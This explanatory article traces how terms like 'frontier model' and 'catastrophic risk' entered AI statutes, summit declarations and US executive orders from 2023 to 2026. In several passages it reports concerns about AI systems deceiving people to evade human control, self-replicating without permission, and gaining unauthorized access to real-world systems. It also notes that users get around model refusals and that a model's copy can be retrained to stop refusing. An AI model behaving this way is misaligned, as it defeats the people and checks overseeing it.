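# Catastrophic-risk language in AI laws and official texts since 2023

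## Where the terms came from and what official texts can do

Catastrophic-risk language in AI law is the vocabulary governments use for the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause very large-scale harm, and for the AI models that might cause it. Most of it entered official documents after the spring of 2023. SB 53, a California statute of 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" as, roughly, a foreseeable risk that one of the most advanced models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. "Systemic risk", a phrase that regulators of banks and online platforms used earlier, plays a similar role in the European Union's 2024 AI Act. New York and Illinois have laws with wording close to California's.

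The terms "foundation model", "frontier model" and "general-purpose AI model" describe the technology rather than the harm, and they determine which companies a law covers. A model here is a program whose numerical parameters a computer adjusts by processing large amounts of data. This process is called training, and the total number of arithmetic operations it takes is the model's training compute. Several of the legal definitions depend on that number.

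Researchers, companies and campaigners were using nearly all of these terms before any legislature voted on them, but they did not agree on what the terms meant.

### "Foundation model"

More than a hundred researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021. Their paper, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), applied it to any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of "downstream" tasks. Their examples included the language models BERT, from Google, and GPT-3, from OpenAI. Developers had previously built a separate system for each task. By 2021 almost every leading language system was adapted from one of a few large models, so any flaw in one of those models passed to everything built on it. The researchers also stressed that large models showed abilities nobody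 had deliberately given them. For example, GPT-3 could take on a new task from a description in ordinary language, which its developers had neither trained it to do nor expected.

The group rejected "language model" as too narrow, since the same method worked for images and proteins. "General-purpose model" caught the range of uses but not the fact that these models are unfinished until someone adapts them. The group also wanted a name that hinted at safety, and "foundation" suggests a structure that can be laid well or badly. The definition doesn't include safety, though, and a small, harmless model such as BERT is as much a foundation model as the largest one. Legislators who want to single out dangerous models, or only the most advanced ones, have to add a condition.

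The European Parliament took up the term "foundation model" in 2023, while it was amending the draft AI Act. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, Parliament kept the Stanford definition's references to broad data and adaptability, added a requirement that the model be "designed for generality of output", and changed "downstream" tasks to "distinctive" ones. Parliament adopted its version of the Act on 14 June 2023, but the term was dropped during negotiations with the member states. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the final Act defines general-purpose AI but not foundation models. "General-purpose AI" is close to the label that the Stanford group had considered and rejected.

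California's legislators then used "foundation model" in SB 53, which is now law. Their definition requires a broad data set, generality of output, and adaptability to a wide range of distinctive tasks. It includes both of Parliament's changes to the Stanford wording, even though the European Union had abandoned Parliament's definition. The overlap is hard to explain except by copying, either from Parliament's text or from something that drew on it.

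### "Frontier"

"Frontier" acquired two meanings in July 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules for "frontier AI models", which it defined as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Its 24 authors came from policy institutes, universities, a law firm, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which the rules would affect.

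The word "could" matters in that definition. Many of the precautions they proposed, such as risk assessments before release, have to happen before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, so a definition limited to models already known to be dangerous would come too late. They thought that the models on the market in mid-2023 did not yet pose such risks and that regulators should assume the next generation might. They gave four examples of a sufficiently dangerous capability:

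- enabling a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons;
- producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals;
- offensive hacking ability that could cause "catastrophic harm";
- evading human control through deception.

They left out narrow models, such as one built only to find toxic compounds, because they thought more targeted rules would suit those better. To identify candidates, they suggested starting with models trained with a very large amount of computation. They also conceded that the definition was too imprecise for regulators to use.

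On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, defines frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The definition no longer mentions danger, only capability. Read literally, it also excludes any model already on the market, since that model is itself one of the existing models, yet the Forum admits only organizations that develop *and deploy* frontier models. Presumably the companies meant models that beat the previous best. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) uses a later definition, from a 2024 British government document, that avoids the problem by covering models that "match or exceed" the most advanced.

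Over time, the two meanings of "frontier" cover different models. Defining it by rank keeps the group small, because a model loses the label when better ones arrive, however much harm it could still do. Under a definition based on danger, a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen keeps the label permanently, and the group grows as cheaper models gain the same ability. Companies that want rules to fall only on the few largest developers have a reason to prefer rank, as do legislators who want to spare small firms. On the day the Forum launched, Confino (2023) described it in the Fortune report *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be...* as a trade organization whose founders wanted a part in writing the regulation.

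The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, called "frontier model" a contested term in its explainer *What is a foundation model?* (2023), and said there was no agreed way to measure whether a model qualifies. It added that people sometimes used training compute as a proxy because compute can at least be measured. Two years later, members of the public who commented on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, still had trouble telling frontier AI, foundation models and artificial general intelligence apart.

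SB 53 uses the proxy as the definition. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), without mentioning danger or rank. Researchers can still do without a compute threshold. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) defines frontier AI by capability alone and acknowledges that the boundary will move. A moving boundary is less useful to a company that has to know before a training run whether it will have legal duties.

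### "Extinction" and "catastrophe"

The language of very large harm reached the general public through two short texts. One was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The letter, which eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It described the danger as "loss of control of our civilization". The word "catastrophic" appears once, in reference to other technologies on which society had held back, such as human cloning, and "extinction" does not appear. No government imposed the pause, but what governments later tried was much closer to the letter's other requests, which included oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large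 pools of computing power.

The term "extinction" came two months later, on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement's brevity probably helped it gain support, because people who disagreed about how AI might cause extinction, or about what to do, could all sign it.

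Neither of the famous texts of 2023 applied "catastrophic" to AI, and SB 53, which uses the word constantly, never mentions extinction. The list in *Frontier AI Regulation* is a closer precursor to the statute. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it arises from one of a few kinds of incident: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control. These include recognizable versions of three of the paper's four examples but leave out the fourth, disinformation.

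Legislators probably chose "catastrophic" over "extinction" because a law needs a harm that can be measured, reported by companies, and proven in court afterwards. Fifty casualties can be counted, but that figure is tiny next to the numbers that scholars of global catastrophe have in mind. The legal term therefore sounds as serious as the academic one but covers far smaller events.

Advocacy groups were also directly involved in the statute. A floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists three as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

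### What each kind of text can do

The same word can appear in a summit communiqué and in a penal clause, and its effect depends on where it stands.

A declaration has the least legal force of the official texts in which these terms appear. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that states often choose that title to show that they are stating aspirations and do not intend to bind themselves. There are exceptions. Britain and China's 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a treaty, and parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights may have become binding through custom. But Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions* says that declarations generally have only political or moral force. A policy paper sets out what one government thinks or plans. It creates no duties either, but it comes from a body with the power to act on it, and officials and companies read it as a sign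 of future law.

An executive order is an instruction from the US president that federal agencies must follow. It can bind private companies only through powers the president already has under the Constitution or an act of Congress, and the next president can revoke it by signing another order.

Many statutes open with passages that explain why the legislature acted, called recitals in the European Union and findings in the United States. Unlike an executive order, these passages create no duties of their own, but they last as long as the law does, and courts consult them when the rest of the text is unclear. One recital of the AI Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters counts as general, while the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model contains no number, so a lawyer arguing about a borderline model would cite the recital. The operative provisions follow the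 recitals or findings, and they impose duties, grant powers and set penalties. Definitions belong with the operative provisions because the duties are written using the defined terms.

SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk" in both its findings and its binding provisions, as the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, shows (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In finding (j), the legislature expresses concern that advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Deleting that finding would not change any company's obligations. The act then defines the term, with thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and another section bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a violation can bring a penalty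 of up to $1 million, which only the state's attorney general can sue to recover.

If such a developer announces that its new model poses no catastrophic risk, but its own tests show that the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon likely to kill hundreds, the attorney general has a case unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. If the tests instead point to a weapon that could injure at most 40 people and destroy little property, the danger is still grave, but the same announcement is true under the statute. This is because the harm falls below the numerical threshold in the statute's definition, which the finding does not include.

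### The turn toward competitiveness, and how to tell whether a term outlasted it

In 2024 and 2025 several governments that had spent 2023 warning about AI began to prioritize growth, investment and competition with foreign rivals. The main events began in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 and Mario Draghi published his report on European competitiveness. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden administration's AI order, and further orders followed. In February 2025 Paris hosted the AI Action Summit and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. California eventually passed a less ambitious bill, SB 53. An analysis by the California Assembly describes SB 1047 as an attempt to prevent "potential catastrophic harms" and SB 53 as a much narrower,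 "very light-touch" bill built on transparency.

Whether a term from 2023 outlasted this turn depends on three questions, which can have different answers: is the word still used, does it still mean the same thing, and does any duty depend on it? A search of the newer texts answers the first. The second requires comparing the old and new definitions, as with Stanford's and California's definitions of "foundation model". The third can be tested the same way as finding (j), by removing the word and checking whether anyone's obligations change.

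The term "foundation model" is gone from the AI Act, but much of its meaning carried over into "general-purpose AI model", and the Act places duties on providers of those models. The word "frontier" has clearly survived in official texts, though SB 53 changes its meaning. The act defines a frontier model by a quantity of computation, rather than by the danger that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind or the rank that the Forum's members preferred. It places duties on developers of these models.

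## International declarations from Bletchley in 2023 to the texts of 2026

On 1 and 2 November 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, representatives of the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England. They agreed that the most advanced AI models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK government published the agreement as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It creates no legal duties and doesn't define "catastrophic", but its wording is a baseline for comparing the texts of later summits.

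### How the Bletchley draft changed

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted the word "catastrophic" in the Bletchley declaration. His officials sent the other governments a draft dated 16 October 2023. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted enough of it to show what the negotiators changed over the next two weeks.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
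|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source of harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Control | systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| What developers should monitor | "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |
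| How to build AI | developers "must" make it safe and trustworthy | they "should" |

The change from "significant" to "serious" makes the sentence slightly stronger, since a significant harm may only be one that isn't trivial. Nearly all the other changes made the wording milder. The word "dangerous" disappeared from the declaration altogether, although Anderljung and colleagues had based their definition of a frontier model on the phrase "dangerous capabilities" that summer.

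The passage on control changed most. In the draft, an AI system might *seek* influence, which implies that it has something like aims of its own. The final wording requires only a gap between what people intend and what the system does, which an ordinary malfunction could produce. A government that considered power-seeking machines science fiction could sign the final version but probably not the draft. There is no public account of who asked for the change. Milligan and Deutsch report that the European Commission wanted attention to advanced systems slipping out of control, so the Commission is unlikely to have asked for the softer phrase.

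The negotiators also defined the "frontier" by combining the two meanings the word had acquired in July, one based on rank and the other on danger. Their definition covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also covers "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", which brings back the narrow systems that Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left out. It is unclear whether a narrow system must also match the most advanced models to count, and whether "today's" refers to November 2023 or to the date when the definition is applied. If it means November 2023, every later model as capable as GPT-4 is a frontier model, including some that now run on a laptop. These ambiguities are harmless in a declaration, because nobody has to decide whether a particular model qualifies.

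In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, welcomed the declaration and read it as an international consensus that frontier systems carry significant risks, with the potential for catastrophic harm "from future developments" if developers neglect safety. The signers, however, placed the danger in the capabilities of "these AI models", which by their own definition included the best models already on sale, not just future ones. But his reading is probably closer to what most of the governments believed, and he was right that the harder test would be whether they cooperated on anything concrete afterwards. They had promised to identify risks together, to develop domestic policies that might differ between countries, and to meet again.

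### Seoul: "severe" instead of "catastrophic"

Governments met in Seoul in May 2024, with Britain as co-host. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union. Compared with the Bletchley Declaration, the list adds Mexico and New Zealand and omits Brazil, Ireland and China. MLex (2024) reported that Chinese officials attended the ministerial meeting but did not join the agreement.

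At Seoul, the ministers kept "frontier" but replaced "catastrophic" with "severe". According to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, they undertook to agree on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe "without appropriate mitigations". This means first assessing the model as if it had no safeguards. A model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent would be over the threshold even if its developer had trained it to refuse, and the question would then be whether the refusals were reliable enough. The Bletchley signers had said that terrible harm was possible, and the Seoul approach would define when a developer should act to prevent it.

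The ministers named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. One was giving non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying itself without permission. The second description is more specific than Bletchley's "issues of control" and restores some of what the negotiators had cut from the October draft. The UK government's release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented the weapons threshold as a main result of the summit, but the ministers set no thresholds and left them for later work.

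Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, went further in a separate document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, stating the thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The companies chose their own thresholds, and no one could penalize them for breaking their promises. The promise to publish a framework still came closer to a later legal duty than anything else in the summit texts of 2023 and 2024, because SB 53 now requires the largest developers in California to publish much the same kind of framework.

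No one explained why "severe" had replaced "catastrophic". The most likely reason is that a threshold has to trigger action well before the worst case, and officials who call it "catastrophic" invite an argument about whether a few hundred deaths would qualify.

### Paris and New Delhi

The third summit, renamed the AI Action Summit, met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with France and India as co-chairs. It produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The signers wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", commended the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, and said they would keep addressing the risks AI poses to the integrity of information. The statement does not use the words "catastrophic", "severe" or "frontier", and it does not mention weapons or systems that escape control. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025)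 lists the statement's five themes as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance.

China signed, along with India, Japan and the European Union. The United States and Britain refused, for largely different reasons. The US government thought the summit process too concerned with risk. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He said he was not dismissing all safety concerns, but he wanted governments to concentrate on opportunity, and he suggested that large companies that ask for safety rules may be protecting themselves from competitors. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* summarizes his warning as one about over-regulation holding back the industry. Britain wanted more in the text about a particular kind of risk. It complained, ITPro also reports, that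 the text did not deal with national security and lacked "practical clarity" on global governance. Britain renamed its AI institute three days later.

The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The preamble to the Indian government's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) begins with the principle of "welfare for all, happiness of all" and states that AI's promise depends on sharing its benefits. The Bletchley Declaration also opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities", but the two texts differ in what follows. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes voluntary principles under seven pillars, which the organizers called chakras, on matters such as access, trust and international cooperation. None of the pillars is about catastrophic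 harm or frontier models.

More than 90 countries and international organizations endorsed the Delhi AI Declaration, about three times as many as had joined at Bletchley. They included the United States, Russia and China, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). The Trump administration had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier, but it presumably gave up nothing by endorsing a list of voluntary principles about growth and access.

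### The texts of autumn 2026

Language about danger returned to the international texts on 21 September 2026, when leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a short appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and the names. The signatories cite "serious risks to safety and security" and insist that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but they do not use the words "catastrophic" or "severe".

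Their reasons, though, are unlike any in the earlier texts. Governments at Bletchley had written about potential harm, whereas the leaders of September 2026 wrote that they had recently seen AI systems get around testing safeguards, exploit vulnerabilities and gain "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They also asked members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that would set standards and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", which revived an idea from Seoul that two later summits had ignored. The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because the leaders did not say who would enforce the testing.

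On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, followed with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its text, which appears in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has the fullest vocabulary of danger of any of these documents since Seoul:

- The signers want to reduce misuse in the cyber and CBRN domains (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and the risks of growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control".
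- They want rapid alerts to prevent "cascading systemic risks", and protected channels for whistleblowers who report systemic risks.
- They agree that the law should make clear who is responsible "in case of large-scale damages".

The word "catastrophic" is again missing from the Paris Call, which does not define any of the phrases used in its place. The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk", but the Call also has signers outside the Union and does not indicate whether they meant the term in the Act's sense. "Large-scale damages" comes closest to California's "catastrophic risk" but lacks its numerical thresholds. "Frontier models" is undefined too, although the companies' promises in the text apply to developers of such models.

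Those promises are more concrete than the vocabulary. Developers commit to disclosing known risks and to building mechanisms that can shut a model down, even while it is in training or in use only inside the company. Their commitment to outside evaluation is weaker, since they will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All signers promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognized, but this places no requirements on a company in a country that has none. The text contains no deadlines and no common limit on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the complaint of CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the Call lacks teeth, and the text makes that hard to dispute.

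The list of signers grew quickly. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), citing a Canadian government statement, counted six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's list already includes three more countries: Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Two weeks later, Macron claimed that 18 heads of state and government had signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed at the start. The United States, China, Google and Meta appear on neither early list.

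António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, spoke on 23 November at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He called on member states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" with common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework ready within a year. He presented the danger largely as "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a few companies and individuals.

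The next day, before the Security Council, he did use the language of catastrophe, but for a narrower risk, where he could say exactly what the catastrophe would be. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he called integrating AI into nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe". For frontier AI systems in general, he asked for "common baselines".

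The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, mainly urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of the Global South. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. For a small state, AI capacity and control are closely related, because a country that cannot test a model has to trust the company that sells it. Mottley told the summit that models should be sold only on the condition that buyers can cut them off in an emergency.

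### Was 2025 a retreat?

People who think governments retreated in Paris have good evidence beyond the missing words. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participating organizations hastily arranged presentations in hotels around the city on security threats and on the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul to deliver by this summit. The organizers gave a back room to the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley to survey the science. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* points out that the Paris statement does not even mention the report, and quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying the declaration "completely ignores" the consensus reached at Bletchley about AI that is smarter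 than humans.

The counterargument is that the summits had different purposes. Sunak called a summit about safety. France renamed the event and expanded it to cover innovation and investment, and Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in AI. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes India as having "widened the lens" from frontier risks to economic growth and social inclusion. On this view, leaving bioweapons out of a text about jobs and access is no more a retreat than leaving them out of a trade agreement, and governments concerned about catastrophic risks could address them elsewhere.

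This explanation is partly right, particularly for India. Many of the governments represented in New Delhi had never had much say in the discussion Britain and the United States began, and access to AI was a more pressing problem for them than losing control of it. But a change of host cannot be the whole explanation, because France hosted in both February 2025 and November 2026, and Macron's government left frontier risk out of the first text and made it the subject of the second. The French organizers also chose the change of purpose in 2025. That choice was a retreat, whatever else it was, because it turned the main international meeting on AI safety into a meeting about investment.

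It was also temporary. The September signers said they returned to the subject because of what AI systems had recently done. Concern was already widespread by then. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) cites a UN count of 135 leaders who raised worries about AI at that month's General Assembly, compared with three in 2017.

The disappearance of the word "catastrophic" is the weakest evidence for the retreat argument. Ministers dropped it in Seoul in May 2024, while Sunak was still prime minister and before any of the events usually taken to mark the turn toward competitiveness. Their text was otherwise more demanding than Bletchley's. The leaders who wrote about loss of control in 2026 did not bring the word back.

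| Text | Characteristic wording | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | signed | signed |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | "severe" risks | signed | did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | "inclusive and sustainable" | did not sign | signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | benefits "shared by humanity" | signed | signed |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | "serious risks to safety and security" | not on the published list | not on the published list |
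| Paris Call, November 2026 | "loss of control" | not on the early lists | not on the early lists |

The Bletchley declaration is the only one of these texts on the dangers of frontier models that both the United States and China signed, and their companies build most of the leading models. The governments that signed in autumn 2026 asked for more than the Bletchley signatories had, including independent evaluation, shutdown mechanisms and perhaps a new international institution, but most of them have no leading developer to regulate. To get around this, Macron argued in his message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they can sell in a signatory's market. That would require legislation, which the Call does not commit anyone to pass.

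## United States executive documents under Biden and Trump

Presidents have set most US federal policy on frontier models through orders that a successor can revoke, so the policy's vocabulary has changed more often than that of any statute.

### Biden's commitments, order and memorandum

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Each company agreed to have internal and external testers attack new models to find flaws before release, a practice called red-teaming. The testers would check whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons, hack or self-replicate, and whether it showed bias or discrimination. Commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market. Five days later, four of the seven companies founded the Frontier Model Forum,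 which similarly defined "frontier" by comparison with existing models.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs to 36 pages and does not contain the words "catastrophic" or "frontier". Its drafters instead used "dual-use foundation model", borrowing "dual-use" from export controls, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses.

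To meet the definition, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, training on broad data, and uses across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks posing "a serious risk" to security, including economic security, or to public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
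- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The three examples of serious risk in Biden's 2023 executive order closely match three of the four dangerous capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues had listed that summer. Both the order and California's SB 53 leave out the fourth, disinformation, so the order is a likely link between the paper and the statute. But the order has no equivalent of SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. "Serious risk" is a lower bar than catastrophe and includes purely economic threats.

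A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block dangerous uses. This was sensible because users often find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone who has a copy of the model can train it to stop refusing. The ministers at Seoul took the same approach to severe risks seven months later. Agencies also began to reuse the definition. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, repeated it almost word for word in the glossary of its report on openly released models.

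Biden attached duties to the term through the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. A company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or showed an intent to develop one, had to keep the government informed about three things:

- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them from attack;
- who held the model's weights, which are its trained parameters, and how the company secured them;
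- how the model performed in red-team tests.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to publish guidance on those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any model tests they had run related to biological weapons, software exploits, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster also had to report it. Companies did not have to pass any test or withhold a model that failed one.

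The definition of "dual-use foundation model" had less effect on these reporting duties than its place in the order suggests. Biden left the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions for reporting, and until it did, general models were covered if they exceeded a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Removing the definition's three examples of harm would not have changed which companies had to report during that period.

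Other parts of the order dealt directly with weapons. The Department of Homeland Security had to study whether AI could help people make weapons and recommend ways to regulate the models that might. Agencies that fund biology research had to require grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

Most of Biden's executive order on AI dealt with matters other than very large harms. Its opening paragraph mentions fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition before national security, and later sections cover topics such as tenant screening and unwanted robocalls. Biden's administration treated the risk of very large harm as one part of a broad program of regulation, and never used a term as strong as "catastrophic" for it.

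The order also called for a national security memorandum, which Biden issued in October 2024. The subject line of the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists American leadership first, the use of AI for national security second, and "safety, security, and trustworthiness" third. The memorandum used the term "frontier AI model", defined as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on public benchmarks. The Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST after the 2023 order, and the memorandum made it the companies' main contact for voluntary tests before release. These tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and malicious behavior by systems acting on their own. Biden's officials were therefore describing frontier risk as a matter of national security and putting leadership first three months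 before Trump took office.

### Trump's revocation and the new name for the institute

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revoking order is titled *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The reporting duties under Biden's order ended when it was revoked.

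Three days later Trump signed a replacement, Order 14179, which made "global AI dominance" the aim of policy. It instructed three presidential advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to lead the writing of an action plan (Federal Register, 2025). The new order had no category of dangerous models, and its only warning about AI systems concerned ideological bias.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The new name includes neither "Safety" nor "Security", the word Britain had substituted for "Safety" in its own institute's name that February. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as an end to regulation "under the guise of national security", yet the center's new tasks included testing models for national security risks. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable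 risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Adding the word "demonstrable" probably narrowed the center's work more than removing "safety" did. Anderljung and colleagues had argued for covering models that could be dangerous, because precautions must be in place before the danger is proven. A center that looks only for demonstrable risks can still test whether a model helps people make a nerve agent, because chemists can check its answers, but it has much less reason to study whether a future system might escape its developer's control.

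The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its introduction declares, "The AI race is America's to win", and most of the plan is about removing regulation, building data centers and exporting American technology. But its last part acknowledges that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, through cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The plan recommends that CAISI work with frontier AI developers to test their systems for these risks. It also recommends research on how to interpret and control AI systems, and revives the idea of requiring federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers.

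The plan also called for NIST to delete references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It kept most of the material on weapons from Biden's order but dropped most of the material on society. It placed no duties on companies.

### The order against state laws

Trump addressed state AI laws in Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In its opening lines, he describes Biden's order as an attempt "to paralyze this industry". The stated goal is national and economic security and "dominance across many domains".

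The order makes three complaints about state AI laws. It says that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. It says that some laws make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. It also says that some laws reach beyond the state's borders and interfere with interstate commerce.

Catastrophic risk is not among those complaints, although California's SB 53 was less than three months old and a draft leaked in November had attacked it for resting on speculation about "catastrophic risk". The signed version does not address whether the risk is real. The drafters may have decided that discrimination law was an easier target, or that a dispute over bioweapons would not help them. The complaint about a patchwork still applies to SB 53, because a company can make it about any state law, even one whose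 purpose it accepts.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so Trump also asked two advisers to draft recommendations for a federal law that would preempt, or override, conflicting state laws. The recommendations were to exempt some kinds of state law, such as those that protect children. Trump has since asked Congress to prioritize child safety in AI legislation, Puresource News reports. By June 2026, a bipartisan draft that would temporarily preempt certain state laws was circulating in Congress, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

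### The review order of June 2026

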